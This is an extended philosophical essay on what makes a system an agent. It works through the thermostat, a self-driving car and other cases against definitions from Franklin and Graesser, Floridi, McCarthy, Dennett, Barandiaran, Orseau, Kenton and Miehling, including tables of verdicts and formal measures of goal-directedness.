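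The "yes" for adaptability is more puzzling, since the rule that McCarthy's thermostat follows never changes. Perhaps the camera would show someone turning the dial and the thermostat then responding differently to the same temperature. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and calls it neither autonomous nor adaptive. To be an agent, it would need autonomy and the ability to regulate its own operating criteria. A footnote refers to a 2011 newspaper article about the Nest, a thermostat that learns.

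The two verdicts may be compatible if they belong to different levels of abstraction. Floridi's main illustration is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie devised in 1961. It has a matchbox for each of 304 positions, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. To make a move, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them, so losing moves eventually disappear.

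An observer can't see Menace adapt in a single game but can see its play improve over a whole tournament. At the tournament level, Floridi counts it as adaptable and therefore as an agent. An observer who can also see the beads and the instruction manual sees only a fixed procedure for changing the contents of some boxes, and at this level Menace is not an agent. Similarly, a thermostat might look adaptable on film, but not once the position of the dial counts as part of its state. Floridi holds that observers choose a level for a reason and have to justify that reason, though how freely they may choose is a problem for any test of this kind.

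Floridi's definition of adaptability also fits the table awkwardly. If adaptability means that a system's interactions can change its rules, a system that doesn't interact can't be adaptable. The solar system should then have a "no" in the last column, unless interactions among its own parts count. Taken literally, the definition also makes the interactivity condition redundant. The autonomy condition is still needed, because without it the thermostat in the table would count as an agent.

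### Does a thermostat believe that the room is cold?

On a long-standing view in philosophy, to act is to do something because of what one wants and believes. If that is right, a thermostat can be an agent only if it has something like a goal and a belief. Well before either test appeared, researchers and philosophers were arguing about whether it does.

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heating is on. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats, and that he defended them partly as a provocation. He thought such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

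McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He prefers to ascribe beliefs that are consistent, come from observation and lead to behaviour that serves the machine's goals, and to ascribe no more of them than the behaviour requires. He ascribes no beliefs to stones, because beliefs would not help to explain anything they do. He admits that ascribing the three beliefs to the thermostat has only modest benefit, but the same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats with quite different internal mechanisms.

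McCarthy gave an example from his own house of how ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can be useful. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the system could not turn off the hot water. He also argued that a thermostat with cut wires still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help someone fix it. But that thermostat is not an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, so anyone who holds both views must accept that some things have beliefs without being agents.

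McCarthy comes closer to the question of agency when he distinguishes deliberate actions from occurrences. He proposes that an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Suppose the setting on a thermostat's dial counts as an intention. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating in a room at 18 degrees, but would not have done so if it had been set to 15. Turning on the heating would then be a deliberate action. The proposal leaves open whether a setting is an intention, and most of the disagreement is now about that question.

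Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, took the opposite view. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies these facts is false. He also argued that the difference between things with minds and things without cannot depend on the observer, or an observer would be free to treat hurricanes as having minds. Futility Closet's *hot air 2* (2024) quotes Searle's recollection of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the three, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

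Searle's best-known argument is that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property by which a belief or a desire is about something. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, and the answers could be convincing, although the person would understand neither questions nor answers. This argument doesn't apply directly to a thermostat made from a metal strip, which runs no program. Searle also held that intentionality in people and animals is a product of causal features of the brain. That excludes the thermostat only if nothing so unlike a brain could have those features. Hardly anyone would dispute this about a strip of metal, but it is a further premise that the Chinese example does not establish.

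McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He had not meant that all machinery has beliefs, and he did not want to ascribe them to telephones, light switches or calculators. Thermostats are sometimes different because ascribing a belief to one can be the best way to express what a person knows about it. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it.

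Dennett's version of this idea is the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on what the thing was built to do. All three work for a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 18. A physicist can calculate how far the metal strip will bend, and anyone who has read the manual will expect the heating to come on. Someone who takes the intentional stance will expect the same, reasoning that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and believes it is colder. The intentional stance has a clear advantage with a good chess program, because it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than to trace the computation.

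On this approach, the thermostat has a few beliefs if any successful prediction from the intentional stance is enough, but if the stance has to improve on simpler descriptions, it has none, at least for someone who knows how it works. Dennett thought that if engineers kept giving a thermostat more senses and more ways of acting, there would be no magic moment when it really began to represent the world. But he did exclude some things, such as a lectern. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but this predicts only that the lectern will stay where it is.

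### A minimal agent or a counterexample?

One argument for counting the thermostat as a minimal agent is that it meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, and whatever meets that definition is an agent. The claim that it meets the definition holds up fairly well if a goal can come from a designer and the furnace counts as part of the system.

The claim that whatever meets the definition is an agent has weaker support. Franklin and Graesser looked for features that clear examples of agents share, which is a good way to find necessary conditions but not sufficient ones. They also warn that their definition "must fail around the edges", and they place the thermostat at the low end of the range. If they are right, the definition alone cannot settle whether a thermostat is an agent.

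The opposing argument treats the thermostat as a refutation:

1. A correct definition of an agent passes only agents.
2. A thermostat is not an agent.
3. Franklin and Graesser's definition passes thermostats.
4. Therefore, their definition is not correct.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first premise is true of a definition that is supposed to say what agents really are. But Franklin and Graesser also hoped for a vocabulary that researchers could use without much ambiguity, and an unexpected member of the class doesn't refute a definition meant for that purpose, though it may be inconvenient.

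The dispute is mainly over the second premise. Searle defends it by treating it as a fact that any theory has to respect. Floridi observes that people accept many classifications that seem wrong at first, such as that whales are not fish. But biologists had good reason for that classification, because whales resemble other mammals in many ways. The thermostat shares one striking feature with people and animals, that its actions affect what it senses later, but it's not obvious that much else follows from this.

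A critic can also defend the second premise by naming something the thermostat lacks. The thermostat doesn't change state unprompted, appraise the significance of what it senses, or have an outcome model. But the critic then has to show that agency requires the missing feature, and should check what else that condition would exclude. A bacterium also passes Franklin and Graesser's definition, and many biologists who would happily deny that the thermostat is an agent would want to count the bacterium as one.

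Even if the refutation succeeds, it shows only that the six clauses are not jointly sufficient. All six could still be necessary, and adding a seventh might make them sufficient. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether the thermostat is an agent that doesn't learn or isn't an agent because it doesn't learn. Engineers can work with either description. The choice matters more when a law or moral principle applies to agents without saying which kind, because it would cover thermostats only under the first description.

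### Why the longer list is not the stricter one

A thermostat meets all six of Franklin and Graesser's clauses but not all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, and the reverse can happen too. One of Floridi's examples is SmartPaint, whose electrical properties change when the structure it covers vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. Engineers can measure the change to see that the structure needs maintenance. At a level of abstraction that includes the vibrations and the electrical properties, but not the workings of the paint, Floridi counts it as an agent. It seems to fail Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reason as the payroll program, because the change doesn't affect the vibrations that it detects later.

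Neither list is stricter in every case, and the number of conditions in each does not predict which one excludes the thermostat. In each list, a single condition decides the case of interest. A test that required only that a system's actions affect what it senses later would exclude the payroll program and pass the thermostat, the same results that Franklin and Graesser's six clauses give together.

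Excluding the thermostat requires adding a condition that it fails, and some conditions work much better than others. Under Floridi's autonomy condition, a thermostat with a timer qualifies as an agent again. If the condition is instead the ability to change its own rule through experience, a timer isn't enough, but a thermostat that learns when its owners come home might still qualify.

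## Whether loose readings make a conjunction trivial again

A condition such as "has a goal" can exclude many things or almost nothing, depending on how strictly someone reads it. If every condition on a list has a loose reading, a conjunctive test may pass nearly as many things as a definition that covers every program.

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complained that most definitions of an agent, including Franklin and Graesser's, rely on notions such as sensing, action and goals without explaining them. Anyone applying such a definition must first decide what those words cover. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore proposed three conditions, individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and read each one strictly.

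### A boundary and norms that come from the system itself

Individuality means that an agent is distinct from its surroundings. An observer can group a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp as a "workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a single system. On the strict reading, the system must define its own boundary. A living cell does this through chemical reactions that continually produce and repair the membrane that holds them together.

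The argument for the strict reading is a regress. If an agent's boundary has to be drawn by an observer, who is also an agent, then somebody else has to draw the observer's boundary, and so on without end. This shows that at least some agents must have boundaries that nobody drew for them, but not that all agents must. People could be individuals in their own right while thermostats have only the boundaries that people give them.

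Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and doesn't merely undergo what happens to it. An agent may not have to supply the energy for what it does. A gliding bird uses the energy of the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does. Statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings may not be enough to identify the asymmetry either. Diving into the sea is an action and falling off a cliff isn't, but the two differ physically for only a split second.

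Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations have the same form for system and environment. The third adds the asymmetry, which is that the system changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's leg muscles change the condition of standing on solid ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

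Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by a standard it can meet or fail to meet. A planet fails this condition because it cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Someone with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it serves no norm of theirs. The strict reading again requires that the norm come from the system, so an observer's opinion about how well it is doing does not count.

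The table gives the verdicts that Barandiaran and colleagues reach on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
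| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No case in the table fails individuality alone, which follows from Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that individuality is a precondition for the other two conditions. Those conditions would make little sense without an individual to have them. If individuality is a precondition, anything that meets the other two conditions also meets it, and removing it from the list would change no verdicts. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that no two of the three conditions are enough. Individuality still matters a great deal, because anything that lacks it also fails the other two conditions.

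The simplest system that passes is something like a protocell, a network of chemical reactions inside a membrane that the network itself produces. It falls apart unless it keeps working, so some conditions are good or bad for it regardless of any observer. It also acts on its surroundings, for example by pumping ions across the membrane against the direction they would drift. On this account, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might have the same kind of organization.

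A thermostat seems to fail the test because its casing would last just as long if it never switched anything on, and its target comes from whoever turns the dial. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system satisfying only norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency.

### Four conditions that depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues get their four conditions from the same account by counting adaptation separately from having a goal. They describe agency as the "logical conjunction" of the last three conditions once someone has chosen a boundary. They argue that each condition depends on a different part of the reference frame, and that the choices in the frame are arbitrary.

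People can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, someone could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Some of the quantities that researchers use to describe an agent change with the boundary, as does the behaviour that is best for it.

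Whether something counts as the source of its action depends on which variables the causal model includes. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could describe the wall as taking the action of falling over. Most people would object that the energy came from the ball and its operator, but this objection requires the ball to be in the model. Abel and colleagues cite work on finding agents in causal models by Zachary Kenton and others, who acknowledge that their results are relative to the choice of variables.

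On a loose reading, even the broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees meets the condition of having a goal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward function behind it. They do find a way to resolve this for problems in which the decision-maker also gains from keeping its choices somewhat random.

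The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. If any change in output counts as adaptation, a thermostat adapts when it turns on the heating as the room cools. But if the system must change the rule it follows, the thermostat is not adaptive, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

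### From "each" to "all at once"

These examples suggest an argument that conjunctive tests are trivial after all:

1. For each condition in the test, there is some reading on which a given system meets it.
2. People may choose readings freely.
3. Therefore, the system passes the test.

Abel and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and not all of their claims are strong enough to support the first premise. About the source of action, for instance, they say only that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not, which leaves open how many systems are like this.

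Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it without more argument. Let A(f) mean that a system meets one condition in frame f, and let B(f) mean that it meets another. Then

$$\exists f\,A(f)\ \wedge\ \exists f\,B(f)\quad\not\Rightarrow\quad\exists f\,\bigl(A(f)\wedge B(f)\bigr)$$

A system may meet each condition under some frame without meeting both under any single frame. For example, a garden sprinkler might have a clock that opens a valve at six every morning. We can grant it the goal of watering the lawn. Suppose that a system is the source of its action if the trigger lies inside its boundary, and that it adapts if its output varies with signals from outside.

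| Where the boundary lies | Source of its action? | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|
| Around the clock and the valve | Yes, the clock triggers the watering | No, it receives no signals |
| Around the valve alone | No, the clock is outside | Yes, it responds to the clock |

The sprinkler meets one condition under each boundary, but never both under the same boundary. Someone who calls it an agent because it acts by itself and responds to signals is using a different boundary for each condition. If the boundary were drawn around both the sprinkler and the gardener, the combined system would meet both conditions, but only because the gardener does.

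This defence is limited because it relies on an example in which both conditions depend on where the boundary is drawn. Abel and colleagues describe a frame as a collection of four commitments. If someone can make each commitment independently, they can fix the boundary and then choose the most generous option for each remaining condition, so that the system meets every condition within a single frame. For the valve, they would count the clock's signal as an input when judging adaptation but leave the clock out of the causal model when judging the source of action.

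It seems reasonable to require that every condition use the same causal model. The sprinkler then fails the test, because the clock triggers the valve if the model includes it, and the valve has nothing to respond to if the model leaves it out. But this requirement doesn't exclude every generous frame. A rock rolling down a hill could still pass if the model included the bumps that change its path but not gravity, its goal were to reach the bottom, and any change of direction counted as adaptation. To exclude the rock, we also need a reason to reject that frame.

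### Fixing the frame, or doing without one

One remedy is to state the frame before judging anything. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to explicit choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look when asking whether the system makes a difference. It compares systems only under matching choices. This prevents anyone from moving the boundary halfway through, and it makes a comparison between a thermostat and a rock meaningful. But someone could still choose, from the start, a frame loose enough for the rock to count as an agent.

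Another remedy is to reject dependence on frames altogether. Kagan and colleagues object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Even if this consequence is unwelcome, it does not show that the view is false. Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems map inputs to outputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and only Class III systems, whose rules change through their own activity, can be agents.

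The thermostat falls short whether it belongs to Class I or Class II, though it isn't entirely clear which. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but "bang-bang" is the engineers' term for control that switches fully on or off. McCarthy's thermostat arguably belongs in Class II, because its output at exactly 20 degrees depends on what happened before. The choice of system boundary matters more than the choice between these two classes. If the system includes the person who adjusts the dial after a chilly evening, it changes its rule through experience and reaches Class III. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between systems and their environments are often fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

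The strict reading of Barandiaran and colleagues has an answer to the boundary problem. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The thermostat's owner would be fine without the thermostat, so the two don't form one system in this sense. Whether a system meets this standard appears to be a matter of fact.

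They had more trouble with asymmetry. They admit that whoever builds the model often has to choose whether a change counts as modulating the interaction or merely as part of it. Ideally, they wanted a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to unlabelled variables to find the agent, its boundary and its norms without further interpretation, but they did not claim to have reached it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports that in 2016 McGregor criticized their definition as difficult to put into mathematical form and proposed interpreting systems from the outside instead.

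### Agents and devices

A frame can also be justified by helping to predict what a system does, which is how Dennett's intentional stance justifies talk of beliefs and goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that it mostly does what is best for that goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

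The method has three steps:

1. Take many possible device descriptions and calculate how probable they make the observed behaviour on average. Call the result M_d.
2. Do the same for many possible goals, and call the result M_g.
3. Give "agent" and "device" an equal chance at the start, and update with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, and usually takes a shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake. The experimenters chose the triangle's path and calculated which kind of description explained it better. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower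 score means a better explanation.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns toward another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
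| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The scores for the magenta balloon differ by 6.85, which means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random path shows that the method only compares the two descriptions, "agent" and "device". Neither predicts random movement well, but the path counts as a device's because "device" predicts it slightly better.

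The classification still depends on the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, so they take the boundary as given. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if the list of possible agents includes ones that switch goals. Without them, the agent score is 92.14 and the path counts as a device's. The four candidate goals are all balloons, so they don't include avoiding walls, which an observer might say is what the wall-following triangle wants. Orseau and colleagues reply that a simple rule for turning explains the path without any such want. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the two explanations.

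The risk of triviality arises even in the mathematics. One version of the method penalizes descriptions that take a long time to compute. Orseau and colleagues observe that "everything may look like an agent" in this version, because the penalty covers every calculation in a device description but not the planning in an agent description. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, which is sensible, but someone has to decide how heavy that penalty should be.

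### Later measures of goal-directedness

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and tries a related approach in more complex environments. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does, allowing for different levels of competence. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

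Under this approach, the zero reward function scores 0. It assigns every outcome the same value, so it gives no reason to expect one action rather than another and predicts behaviour no better than guessing. Because the zero function is compatible with any behaviour, a loose reading that requires only compatibility would attribute this goal to anything. Requiring a goal to improve prediction rules out that reading.

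The broken thermostat is harder to dismiss. Suppose its dial is equally likely to be at 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and the room always reaches whichever temperature the thermostat selects. A working thermostat selects the temperature on its dial, while the broken one always selects 20. The formula then gives the following scores, out of a maximum of 1.10.

| What the goal concerns | Working thermostat | Broken thermostat |
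|---|---|---|
| The temperature of the room | 0 | 1.10 |
| Whether the room matches the dial | 1.10 | 0 |

The goal of keeping the room at 20 predicts the broken thermostat's behavior perfectly. The working one chooses all three temperatures equally often, so no preference among temperatures predicts its choices better than chance. If the goal is to match the dial, the working thermostat gets the high score and the broken one gets the low score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. At the extreme, any system without randomness gets the highest score for goals about its own outputs, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would reveal little.

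In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that such scores measure the fit between a system and a model of it, rather than an objective property of the system. One of their arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run through the maze fits all three. We could try to tell these apart by swapping the cheese for something else, but finer distinctions always remain. The argument is stronger against claims about which goal a mouse has than against the claim that it has one, because all three candidates predict the run better than chance.

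Simplicity doesn't settle the choice of goal either. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns what someone wants into what they do. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible. They argue that the second explanation is about as simple as the first. An explanation with no preferences, in which the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, is among the simplest. Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, and the complexity of an explanation can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two languages.

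They conclude that observers need assumptions they can't get from observation alone. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually chooses the best action for its goal, which excludes the perverse tea drinker from the start. This assumption is part of the frame, though it is modest and hard to avoid for anyone who wants the word "goal" to explain behaviour.

Predictions can also fail outside the conditions in which the agent was observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent. A goal that accurately predicts an agent's moves in one maze may therefore be a poor guide to its moves in another.

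### Arbitrary, or only relative?

Verdicts about agency might be relative in the same harmless way as motion. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. Neither statement is arbitrary, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. The comparison is incomplete, however, because Abel and colleagues have not yet rigorously defined a reference frame for agency, and there is no rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another.

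*How Do Causes Depend on Us*, a philosophical work on causation, distinguishes two kinds of claim. The first contains a hidden parameter, so it is true or false only once the context supplies a value. The second is about an objective pattern, one of many in the world, and facts about us explain only why we care about that one. If claims about agency are of the first kind, "the thermostat is an agent" is incomplete until someone names a frame. If they are of the second kind, we could call many objective properties agency, and our interests determine which one we give that name. Either way, once it is clear what someone is claiming, they can be wrong about it.

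Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing one are defensible and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. If some choices are more defensible than others, "arbitrary" is too strong. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. He says that control theorists see minimal agency in its feedback loops, developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour, and computer scientists see optimization without true agency. He adds that cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent because it has no mental representation of a goal.

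These descriptions lead to different predictions. The one Hallgren attributes to cognitive science implies that the slime mould won't carry anything it learns in one maze over to another, which an experiment could check. He holds that each description succeeds in some contexts and that none is simply wrong. Where two of them predict the same behaviour, the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "agent".

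Some verdicts also hold under more changes of frame than others. The generous frame that made the rolling rock count as an agent left out gravity, so anyone who used it would be bad at predicting where rocks go. The verdict on the thermostat is far more sensitive. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". A slightly different measure of simplicity could change the verdict in either direction.

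## Requiring an outcome model and adaptation: the self-driving car

"Start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the target" describe a thermostat about equally well, as long as the heater works normally. The two descriptions imply different behavior if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. In a cold room, a system pursuing the target would leave the cooler off, but a thermostat turns it on and keeps it running as the room gets colder.

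In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use changes like this one to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't consider it an agent.

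### A mouse on ice

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If p is the chance that the mouse ends up where it chose and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, then choosing right gets the cheese with probability

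$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term covers reaching the right-hand square and finding the cheese there, and the second covers slipping to the left and finding it there. The table gives the results for the original conditions and three variations.

| Ends up where it chose (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Gets cheese by choosing right | Gets cheese by choosing left | Better choice |
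|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side, so it should head away from the cheese. A mouse that had only learned to head for the cheese would adjust to the second row but not to the third.

To test whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes one feature of the situation, keeps the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the squares repeatedly under the new conditions and observing the rule it settles on. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would not show whether the mouse can adapt, because the mouse would have had no chance to discover the change.

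The same kind of experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. But it would still care where the cheese was even if getting it had no further effect, so the cheese is the goal and the position is a means. This result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its goal.

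Kenton and colleagues claim two advantages for their test over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. The comparison relies on a goal giving a shorter description of a system's behaviour, which is hardly possible when the system makes only one choice between two options. It also considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The disadvantage of Kenton and colleagues' test is that someone has to change the world and see what happens, rather than just observe the system. This is easy in a software simulation but may be difficult elsewhere.

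### The thermostat and its designers

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. But if its designers had known the heater would do this, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training ends, the policy is normally frozen and no longer adapts to changes in the environment, so it generally doesn't count. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight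 that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

A reader who commented on an online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and would find it highly counterintuitive to count a system together with its creation process as an agent. The objection has some force. The thermostat's designers are clearly agents, so the larger system may pass only because it includes them, as the garden sprinkler did when the boundary included the gardener. Still, the larger system does explain why the thermostat seems to have a goal, because it includes the people who chose the thermostat's rule, and they had one.

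### Functional agency

Miehling and colleagues modify this definition to give three conditions for functional agency. A system must generate actions toward an objective, have an outcome model, and maintain or improve its performance by adapting to changes in that model. Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns only what a system would do, so requiring an outcome model adds a condition about what is inside the system.

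Functional agency requires autonomy in choosing means, but the objective may come from somebody else. This differs from the strict test of Barandiaran and colleagues, which a thermostat fails partly because a person sets its target. The thermostat also fails to qualify for functional agency, but for other reasons, which Miehling and colleagues set out in a table comparing several systems. These are the table's entries for the thermostat and the self-driving car.

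| Condition | Thermostat | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Action generation | Reactive: heats or cools according to the measured temperature | Stateful: steers and brakes according to the estimated state of the car and its surroundings |
| Outcome model | None: the model is implicit in the design | Intervention: models how steering and braking affect position and speed |
| Adaptation | None: follows fixed temperature thresholds | Contextual: adjusts its driving to conditions |

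A reactive system responds only to what it senses at the moment. A stateful system also keeps a summary of its situation, so a stateful car can allow for a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. McCarthy's thermostat is not strictly reactive, because at exactly 20 degrees it carries on with whatever it was doing before. It meets the condition either way, since reactive behaviour is enough.

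The thermostat's other two entries are related. Its designers knew that heating warms a room, and the rule they chose works only because that is true. No part of the thermostat represents this fact, so no part can change if the fact does. The car has a model that predicts where it will be if it brakes or turns, and it can use those predictions to choose between braking and turning.

### Pearl's three levels

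"Intervention" is the middle level of a hierarchy of causal knowledge from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level answers a different kind of question:

- **Association:** How warm are rooms in which the heating is on?
- **Intervention:** How warm will a room become if someone turns the heating on?
- **Counterfactual:** Last night the heating was off and the room was cold. Would it have been warm if the heating had been on?

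In symbols, the three questions ask for

$$P(\text{warm}\mid\text{on}),\qquad P(\text{warm}\mid do(\text{on})),\qquad P(\text{warm}_{\text{on}}\mid\text{off},\ \text{cold})$$

The "do" means that someone sets the heating to "on", regardless of what would otherwise have controlled it. The subscript in the last expression refers to how the room would have been if the heating had been on, given that it was in fact off and the room was cold.

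The answers can differ sharply. In a house with a thermostat, the heating is mostly on when the rooms are cold, so someone who knew only this association might turn the heating off to warm the house. Someone who knows the effect of intervening won't make that mistake, but may still get the counterfactual wrong. The heating usually makes a lot of difference, but it might have made little last night if a window was open the whole time.

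Miehling and colleagues place language models at the level of association, self-driving cars at intervention and people at counterfactuals. Association therefore counts as the lowest grade of outcome model. This is generous, because a system that relies on an association can choose exactly the wrong action. A system could have an outcome model by this standard and still be unable to use it to adapt.

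### Does slowing down in the rain count as adaptation?

A car that slows down when it rains changes its output because its input has changed. A thermostat does the same when the room gets colder, but only the car is listed in the table as adapting. There is a good reason for this distinction, because rain changes what the car's actions achieve, while a colder room doesn't change what the heater does. On a wet road, the same pressure on the brakes takes longer to stop the car.

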